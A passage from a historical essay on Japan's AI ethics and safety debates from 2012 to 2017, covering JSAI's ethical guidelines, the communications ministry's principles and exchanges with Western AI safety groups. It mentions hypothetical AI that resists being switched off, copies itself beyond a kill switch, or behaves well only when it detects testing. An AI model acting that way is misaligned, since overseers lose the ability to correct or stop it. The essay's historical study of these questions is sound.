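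The second question, whether to regulate AI, divided them. Takeda and Matsubara, JSAI's president, thought regulation was either undesirable or impossible. Yamakawa favoured some limits on how people use AI, and Hattori wanted rules wherever a risk was visible. Shiono warned that regulation always serves the purposes of whoever imposes it, and that regulators might keep using AI while forbidding it to others.

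Matsuo then asked what the committee should do. Takeda said that no AI would design itself for about 20 years, so the committee should work on the ethics of the human designers. He added that artificial things have not gone through natural selection and might therefore do harm.

### From a draft code to guidelines

The committee roughly followed Takeda's suggestion. Matsuo said in 2017 that the members had repeatedly discussed what "AI ethics" meant without reaching a conclusion, and could hardly agree on what AI was. They decided to start with the ethics of researchers.

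They also worried that others would write rules for AI first. In his slides for the June 2016 convention, Matsuo warned that people outside the AI community might issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought. He didn't want the subject to become a political or marketing tool.

The committee presented a draft code of ten articles at that convention on 6 June. The philosopher Shun Tutiya supported the idea of a code but not everything in the draft. He argued that AI researchers should not discuss the ethics of AI until they had decided what responsibility they had to society for their own results. He compared the code to the Hippocratic oath and said it would also show that the researchers weren't a cult. He found that some articles overlapped, asked for a "meta-article" about following the code and getting others to follow it, and advised the committee not to promise what it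 couldn't do.

In February 2017, JSAI's board approved the revised text, which has nine articles, as "ethical guidelines". The guidelines differ from the draft in three important ways.

Article 5 of the guidelines covers safety and, unlike the draft, mentions control. Under it, members recognise their responsibility for controlling AI and keep "controllability" in mind whenever they develop or use it. They also try to give users proper information and warnings.

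The committee also changed its attitude to the public. Under the draft, researchers were to "enlighten" the public and correct its mistakes about AI, but under the guidelines they are to listen to the public and learn from it. The change was wise, because the cover of the society's own journal had recently caused offence.

Finally, the board weakened many of the duties. In the draft, researchers "must" eliminate threats to human safety, but in the guidelines they "endeavour" to do so. Takeda said the board had chosen such wording to avoid imposing obligations. Members still "must" warn society about potential dangers in the AI they develop, but nobody checks whether they do. Matsuo (2017) wrote in an English statement that the committee had no immediate plan to test papers or research projects against the guidelines and mainly wanted to start a conversation.

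### Article 9

The first eight articles are about JSAI's members. Article 9, which was not in the draft, is about AI itself. For an AI to become a member of society, or something equivalent, it "must be able to comply" with the guidelines just as JSAI's members do.

Article 9 sets a condition for an AI to become a member of society. It does not cover an AI that nobody regards as a member, however powerful it is, and people remain responsible for such a system under the earlier articles. Article 9 also requires only that an AI be able to comply, so a machine might meet the requirement without actually complying.

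Matsuo explained that the rule was meant to be recursive. If people built a very advanced AI, it would have to follow the guidelines, and so would any AI that it built. This addresses Yamakawa's fear that an AI's successors might not be as kind as the original, but it doesn't give engineers a way to pass good behaviour on. If, for illustration, each generation had a 99% chance of passing it on intact, the chance that it survived 100 generations would be about 37%.

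It is easy to imagine a machine following some of the guidelines. Engineers can restrict its access to personal data and try to train it not to make false claims about its abilities. Article 8 is harder to apply to a machine because it commits members to constant self-improvement, which for a person means study. A machine that followed it literally would keep increasing its own abilities, which is the process that people who fear the singularity want to control. The committee seems to have written the article with people in mind and then applied it to machines unchanged.

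Danit Gal raised other doubts at JSAI's next convention, on 24 May 2017. About half the audience were not JSAI members, according to JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」（2017/5/24）* (2017). Gal represented an ethics initiative of the IEEE, an international engineers' association. She praised the guidelines for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, and called this revolutionary. But she asked whether it was a good idea to build AI that imitates people when so much about human intelligence is unknown.

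She also saw a risk of a double standard, in which people would expect a machine to be as rational and moral as a human being although it could not yet bear responsibility for its decisions. She thought that if JSAI wanted to treat AI as a member of society, it also had to give AI duties and responsibilities, and that the committee had not worked this out. Her third question was whether people should treat AI as an equal, a servant or a superior.

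The drafters gave different replies. Matsuo said that Japanese people were used to the idea of living with robots, from Astro Boy and from the traditional belief in countless gods. He said the committee had included Article 9 to make readers ask whether a machine could really follow ethical guidelines. Hori said the committee took no position on whether AI was equal to people, since that was for society to decide. Hase thought that nobody could yet define a standard more ethical than the human one, but that JSAI might rewrite Article 9 if AI became more ethical than people.

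Nishida had a practical reason for pushing for the article. AI was beginning to drive cars and trade shares, so its decisions could kill people or lose them money. People have long experience of making rules for one another but little of making them for machines. He thought that giving AI a social or legal position, somewhat like a company's, would let people use that experience.

This is the best of the replies, because a court can fine a company even though the company has no feelings or conscience. But a company has assets to pay the fine and directors who don't want to lose them. If the law treated an AI as a person, its owner could give it no money and leave it to take the blame. Gal's objection about responsibility therefore stands, and Matsuo's reply does not address it.

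Yamakawa, also on the panel, connected Article 9 to the technical problem of control. He thought that generality by itself needed little special warning, since AI's generality and its effects would both grow gradually. This is hard to reconcile with his view that human-level AI might become far superhuman within days or months. He worried more about autonomy, because means could turn into goals, as in his chess example. This time he compared the AI to a child who learns to value money for its own sake.

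He wanted kill switches at several levels, but also methods for detecting dangerous new goals and preventing them from forming. He said this led back to Article 9 and the question of how to give AI a humanlike ethical sense. Researchers abroad called this problem value alignment, and unlike the committee, he treated it as an engineering task.

Members of the public who sent comments also asked why the guidelines left out dual use (research that serves both civilian and military purposes) and whether JSAI had confused present AI with future AI. Some wanted lawyers and professional ethicists on the committee. Shiono said that Japan had almost no discussion of autonomous weapons.

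### Bringing in social scientists

The AGI researchers had started their own discussion of society before the guidelines existed. Two papers at SIG-AGI's first workshop, in December 2015, argued for working with other disciplines.

Sakurai was much more pessimistic about jobs than the Hakodate panel. He argued that AGI might force people to compete with machines, that the machines were certain to win, and that people would lose their jobs. He concluded that AGI researchers and social scientists would have to redesign society together.

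The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the technology. Takeda's history of work shows people moving to jobs that machines couldn't yet do. An AGI can by definition learn the new jobs too, so the history may be a poor guide. Still, better machines don't always put people out of work. If machines were scarce, their owners would use them where they had the greatest advantage and pay people to do the rest. But software is cheap to copy, and the remaining jobs might not pay enough to live on.

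The title of Ema's paper places AGI between romance and reality. She expected AGI to influence how people live and what they value, so she wanted many different groups to take part "upstream", while researchers were still choosing their aims and designs. She also recommended managing risks and discussing them with the public before a crisis. JSAI had not done this with its cover, and had to explain it after people were already angry.

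Early involvement has a well-known difficulty, which the British writer David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, companies and customers depend on it and change is expensive. In 2015 no one knew how to build an AGI, so citizens could hardly have said much about its design. But they could say which decisions they wanted to keep for themselves, since that required no technical forecast.

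Ema helped run AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility), a group that studied such questions. It grew out of conversations among younger researchers after the cover dispute, and brought together people from AI, the humanities and the social sciences. Hattori, from the ethics committee, and Ichise, from SIG-AGI, took part. In one survey, the group asked AI researchers, social scientists and others how far people should leave activities such as driving and child care to machines.

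The AI Society Meeting was another informal series. Koichi Takahashi, who had worked on BriCA, started it with the economist Tomohiro Inoue. Its discussions covered philosophy, economics, law, politics and society. Inoue shared Sakurai's concern. In a popular 2016 book, he suggested that by about 2045 only a tenth of Japan's population might still have work, and he recommended a basic income.

These groups had no power over developers, and the same few people kept appearing in them. The overlap made it easy to carry ideas between groups, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence of wider support. By 2017 the subject also had a regular place in the AGI group's programme. According to JSAI's call for papers for that May's convention, SIG-AGI named its session "Artificial general intelligence and its effects on society".

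### The communications ministry's principles

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications began studying the effects of AI in February 2015. A year later it set up a conference on "AI networking", the connection of AI systems to one another and to the internet. In April 2016, when Japan hosted the G7 information technology ministers, the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that they discuss common principles for AI development. Her draft listed eight principles, including transparency, safety, accountability and controllability, meaning people's ability to control networks of AI systems.

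The ministry held an international forum on these plans at the University of Tokyo on 14 and 15 March 2017. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that about 200 people filled the hall. The speakers included Edward Felten, who had advised the White House on technology, and Greg Corrado of the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group. Hori, who was on JSAI's ethics committee and was also technical adviser to the ministry's subcommittee on the principles, spoke on the risk panel where Yamakawa suggested his kill switch.

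In July 2017 the ministry published a fuller draft with nine principles for international discussion. On controllability, it said developers should assess the risk of losing control of a system before releasing it, for example by testing it in a laboratory or another closed environment. They should also consider whether people, or other AI systems they trust, could supervise it effectively and intervene by shutting it down, disconnecting it from the network or repairing it.

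This is close to what Yamakawa had proposed, including AI that monitors other AI, though the ministry may have reached the same ideas independently. Disconnection, like his kill switch, would come too late for a program that had already copied itself. A clever system might also behave well in a closed test because it could tell it was being tested. The ministry intended the guidelines mainly for narrow AI already in use, where these problems are much less serious, but it did not rule out applying them to AGI.

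The draft's safety principle recommends inherent safety, as Ichisugi had in 2014, along with protective devices such as automatic brakes. But the ministry applied inherent safety only to physical machinery, for example by limiting the energy of moving parts, whereas Ichisugi had suggested limiting a robot's intelligence.

All of this was voluntary, and developers could ignore the guidelines without breaking any law. The ministry wanted principles that other countries could accept, and did not want to slow research with regulation.

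### Did the debate move from jobs to control?

Yamakawa described how the Japanese debate about AI changed. At first the media asked whether AI would take people's jobs, and specialists usually answered that it hardly ever did. In 2015 people began to accept that it might. Around 2016 they turned to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and applied it to driverless cars. By 2017, he said, they were discussing how to make AI transparent and controllable.

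His sequence fits some of the evidence. Matsuo's first question at Hakodate in 2015 was about jobs, which were also Sakurai's subject that December. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Matsuo and Nishida's 2016 article for JSAI's journal, begins with a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. In 2017 JSAI published guidelines that mentioned controllability, and the ministry held its forum.

But people still discussed the older subjects. Matsuo and Nishida wrote that the media were discussing job losses every day in 2016. They also raised legal questions that don't fit Yamakawa's sequence, including who owns a model trained on other people's data, and whether people need a right to have small offences overlooked now that cameras could catch every minor traffic violation. They noted that Japanese privacy law protects information that can identify a person, but what counts as identifying depends on how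 good the recognition software is.

Discussion of control also began earlier than the sequence suggests. Ichisugi wrote about it in 2014, the ethics committee discussed uncontrollable superintelligence in February 2015, and the ministry's principles included controllability and transparency from April 2016. Yamakawa's account is therefore more accurate for the media than for specialists. By 2017 the specialists' concern about control had reached official documents, mostly in a milder form that dealt with AI already in use.

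## Contacts with the English-speaking AI safety community

Yamakawa and Matsuo were the Japanese AGI group's main links to AI safety researchers abroad. Yamakawa met some of them in Oxford in December 2012, seven months before the reading group began and a year and a half before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

### Two conferences in Oxford

Most of the speakers at AGI-12, the conference that prompted Yamakawa to start AGI activities in Japan, were trying to build general intelligence. Yamakawa spoke about how the workings of the hippocampus could help engineers build an AGI. According to the programme in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012), Goertzel and Joscha Bach led a discussion later that morning about a shared roadmap for the field. The Japanese group later translated a roadmap article, among other texts, for JSAI's journal.

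The programme also included work on safety. Bostrom gave a keynote called "The Superintelligence Control Problem", and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin presented papers on avoiding unintended AI behaviour and on designing safe AI. The Oxford Martin School's *CALL FOR PAPERS* advertised a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety. The Singularity Institute, which soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid for the prize.

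Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, organised a second conference, AGI-Impacts, which began on 10 December at the same college and overlapped with the end of AGI-12. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, wrote that the vast majority of the roughly 150 people at AGI-12 also attended AGI-Impacts. He and his colleagues had accepted 11 of the 39 papers submitted, and most of the submissions were about risks.

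Several of the talks dealt with problems that Japanese researchers later took up. Omohundro presented the argument about a chess machine that Yamakawa credited to him in 2015. In Omohundro's version, the machine might rob banks. This is the clearest case of an idea reaching the Japanese group from the Oxford speakers, though Yamakawa could also have read a version that Omohundro published in 2008.

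Miles Brundage argued that the nature of ethics itself seriously limits attempts to give machines moral rules. Yamakawa may have had this talk in mind when he recalled an ethics specialist saying that human ethics contains contradictions. Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues examined five famous predictions about AI and judged them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Goertzel described a design for an AI that might keep its original, benevolent goals while it improved itself. Yamakawa later worried that an AI's successors might not keep such goals.

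Yamakawa reported on both conferences in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in May 2013. The report was at most four pages long, judging by the page numbers in the society's contents list. The institute also put some of the Oxford talks online, including Omohundro's and Brundage's, according to the forum post *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*.

JSAI printed Yamakawa's report at the end of its feature on the singularity. The Oxford speakers avoided that word. Müller wrote that the term was "pretty much discredited in academic circles" and that none of the papers in the conference volume used it to describe the future of AI. He associated it with Kurzweil's optimism and with the mistake of equating intelligence with computing power. In Japan, the economy ministry co-hosted a "Singularity Summit" the following year.

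Ichisugi could have heard Bostrom's main arguments from Yamakawa. The two had been working together since 2013, and Yamakawa had attended an Oxford conference where Bostrom spoke about controlling superintelligence. So although Ichisugi presented his safety proposals two months before *Superintelligence* came out, the dates don't prove that he developed them independently of Bostrom.

### The 2023 forecast

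Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that he gave his early forecast of 2023 for AGI in a survey by Bostrom and others at the Future of Humanity Institute. Müller and Bostrom polled people at the two Oxford conferences, so he probably answered the survey there.

They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from everyone they polled, in Oxford and elsewhere, were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Yamakawa didn't say which of the three chances he meant by his answer of 2023. It was close to the median for a 10% chance, but 17 years earlier than the median for a 50% chance.

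Forecasts like these soon reached a wider audience in Japan. According to Dentsu-ho, Goertzel told the 2015 *WIRED* summit that the experts' median forecast was 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence.

### Matsuo at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for researchers funded by the institute, then two and a half days of discussion among specialists from AI, economics, law, ethics and philosophy. Yamakawa told the institute's interviewers that Matsuo took part.

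JSAI's board approved the ethical guidelines from Matsuo's committee the next month, so Asilomar could have influenced two additions to the draft, controllability and Article 9. But the communications ministry had already proposed controllability in 2016. Article 9 also differs from the nearest Asilomar principle, which calls for people to apply strict safety and control measures to AI that improves or copies itself. Article 9 instead requires the AI itself to be able to follow the rules.

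Asilomar had a clearer effect on JSAI's journal. Yamakawa, by then its editor-in-chief, said participants at the conference had been unable to agree on when human-level AI would arrive. He thought the public should hear what specialists believed even if they disagreed, because the media tended to stir up controversy. He gave this as a reason for the series "Singularity and AI", which he planned as a calm technical discussion.

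### Two terms that were hard to translate

The institute recorded its interview with Yamakawa on 5 April 2017, three weeks after the ministry's AI forum in Tokyo. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, had spoken at the forum. (Yamakawa dated it to 14 and 15 March, but the registration page gives 13 and 14 March.)

To support his hope that a brain-like AI would share human values, Yamakawa gave the example in the interview of an AI that looks after children and therefore has to understand a child's feelings. He said this seemed equivalent to the "value alignment" that the Future of Life Institute and others discussed.

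Yamakawa's example covers only understanding, which is related to value alignment but not equivalent to it. A childcare robot might know exactly what frightens a child and use that knowledge to keep the child quiet. Value alignment concerns what the robot is trying to achieve, which understanding alone doesn't determine.

He warned about translating "existential risk" literally as "survival risk", because the words have different nuances in Japanese. A reader might, for example, think of danger to one person or company.

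His own definition, a crisis that threatens the survival of the human race, already left out some of the meaning. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An unshakeable dictatorship could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The phrase "intelligent life" also leaves room for Yamakawa's view that intelligence, rather than the human species, deserves to survive.

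By 2024 Yamakawa was using vocabulary that had come from abroad. One term was *sonzairon-teki risuku*, literally "ontological risk". It sounds more like a philosophical problem than a danger to life, so he explained beside it that he meant an effect on humanity's survival. For "AI alignment" he spelled the English word in Japanese characters.

The institute published the full interview on 12 October 2017 and a much shorter version 11 days later. The editors cut the childcare example and the remark about translation. In their introduction to the shorter version, they promised to explain why the Japanese think of AI differently from many people in the West. But Yamakawa began his answer on that subject by saying that people in different countries have more in common than divides them. He then turned to Astro Boy and the belief that spirits live in all things.

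### Three meetings in Tokyo

On 10 and 11 October 2017, the University of Tokyo's AI centre hosted a symposium called "AI and Society", which brought many of the people Yamakawa and Matsuo had met abroad to Tokyo. *AI & Society Symposium* (2017), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists CSER speakers including Tallinn, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped organise AGI-Impacts.

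Ryota Kanai, who ran the Tokyo AI start-up Araya, was one of the organisers. In *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, he counted 560 visitors over the two days. He wrote that groups abroad were deepening their discussion of AI and society and settling on guidelines at meetings such as Asilomar. Five years after Oxford, he still thought Japan's activities needed to be connected with theirs.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and another founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave an overview of technical safety research. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, Krakovna (2017) found Japanese researchers more willing than Western ones to discuss human-level AI and consciousness. Most were curious about long-term problems but more interested in the ethics of present-day AI. She had spent only a week in Japan, but her impression fits the earlier debates about the singularity.

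A smaller meeting, Beneficial AI Tokyo, followed on 12 October. Kanai put the attendance at 90 and CSER at about 100, more than half of them from Japan and nearby countries. Participants were not to reveal who had said what. According to the programme in the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, Takeda spoke for JSAI and Matsuo for the Japan Deep Learning Association, while Nishida joined the closing panel. The 13 discussion topics included technical safety, regulation and how to avoid an AI arms race.

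Attendees endorsed *The Tokyo Statement*, a short declaration from the University of Tokyo, and invited others to sign it online. It calls for cooperation instead of competition and for AI that is "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust". It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, which probably made it easier to agree on.

The signatories also wanted developers to align AI with "the values of the communities in which it will be deployed". The Asilomar principle refers to human values in general. The Tokyo wording is closer to Matsuda's worry that a foreign AI would bring foreign values to Japan, and it doesn't require finding values that everyone shares. But one AI may serve many communities, and the signatories did not say whose values it should follow when the communities disagree.

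Fourteen people met at Araya's office on 13 October to discuss the race to build powerful AI. They included Yamakawa, Ema and Kanai, as well as Tallinn, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Danit Gal, who had questioned JSAI's Article 9 in May. GoodAI, the Czech company whose contest Dwango's laboratory had helped with, organised the workshop. It had hosted an earlier one in Prague in May with no participants from Japan (GoodAI, 2017), and much of the agenda therefore came from Europe.

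Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, all of GoodAI, summarised the discussion. The main fear was that developers would neglect safety to finish first and that only a few people would share the benefits. The group's working assumption was that developers were then competing over narrow AI and would, in perhaps 15 years, openly race to build a self-improving AGI that gave the winner everything. Some participants suggested alternatives, such as several developers advancing together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the early space race.

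One proposal was to make coming second acceptable, so that nobody would race for fear of the fate Matsuda had predicted for the losers. Another was to ask developers to write rules as if someone else would win, which would give them a reason to protect the losers.

The group didn't settle on a solution. Its members were unsure whether the race was bad, since competition can produce better work, and they preferred guiding it to stopping it. Yamakawa and GoodAI were both trying to build AGI, so they had a vested interest in that conclusion. The discussions led to a public contest for ideas, which *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo* (Rosa, 2017) announced for 18 January 2018.

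### Where the Japanese ideas came from

The October meetings came too late to be the source of the main Japanese proposals. The table lists each idea's earliest known date, the source its author named, and the closest English term.

| Idea | First known date | Source named | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves AI (Yamakawa) | Late 1990s, by his own recollection | None | Recursive self-improvement |
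| Computers overtake people in 2045 (Matsuda) | 2012 | Kurzweil | Technological singularity |
| An AI with Japanese values (Matsuda) | May 2014 | None | Value alignment |
| Robots with no more strength or intelligence than they need (Ichisugi) | May 2014 | Mukaidono | Inherent safety, capability control |
| A reward system that keeps self-preservation weak (Ichisugi) | May 2014 | None | Corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) |
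| A shared ecosystem of people and AIs (Yamakawa) | July 2015 | None | No close equivalent |
| A chess machine that resists being turned off (Yamakawa) | August 2015 | Omohundro | Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same means) |
| Redesigning society to reduce the risk of AGI (Sakurai) | December 2015 | None in the abstract | Technological unemployment |
| AI able to follow its makers' ethical rules (JSAI) | February 2017 | None | Machine ethics |
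| A network kill switch (Yamakawa) | March 2017 | None | Off switch |
| Danger that grows with the number of people able to destroy humanity (Yamakawa) | April 2017 | None for the calculation | Vulnerable world hypothesis |

A lack of references ("None") is weak evidence that an idea was original. Ichisugi had only two pages, and Yamakawa was often speaking to interviewers, who don't expect references.

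The best evidence for independent origins is Yamakawa's account of his early career. He told the Future of Life Institute that in the late 1990s he realised the importance of what he called "creative intelligence", now called recursive self-improvement. He learned only in the late 2000s that others had thought of it long before. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described it in 1965. Similarly, during his doctoral research on reinforcement learning, Yamakawa took about two years to hear of Chris Watkins's work on Q-learning. He was recalling these events decades later, but researchers could easily reinvent an idea when news of others' work travelled slowly.

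That explanation doesn't work for what Yamakawa wrote after Oxford, but some of his later ideas still look original. He described the room full of bombs in 2017, two years before Bostrom published his "vulnerable world hypothesis", which covers technologies that would let small groups devastate civilisation. Rees had already raised a similar fear, so Yamakawa's own contribution was mainly the half-life calculation. His ecosystem of people and AIs has no obvious foreign model.

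Foreign influence best explains the scenarios of danger. Matsuda's timetable came from Kurzweil and the chess machine from Omohundro. The source of the kill switch is less certain. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, who had both presented papers in Oxford in 2012, published a method for interrupting a learning system without teaching it to resist. Yamakawa may have known of it, but an off switch is a common enough idea that he could have thought of it himself.

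A third possibility is that Japanese researchers combined foreign scenarios with domestic safety engineering. This fits Ichisugi, who applied Mukaidono's principle of inherent safety to robots that might copy or modify themselves, extending it from a machine's strength to its intelligence. However, inherent safety did not originate in Japan. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz popularized it in the late 1970s with the slogan "what you don't have can't leak".

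The communications ministry's 2017 draft fits less well, because it did not extend inherent safety to intelligence. Yamakawa, who contributed more of the ideas in the table than anyone else, drew little on safety engineering and more on evolution, brain research and arguments he had encountered abroad.
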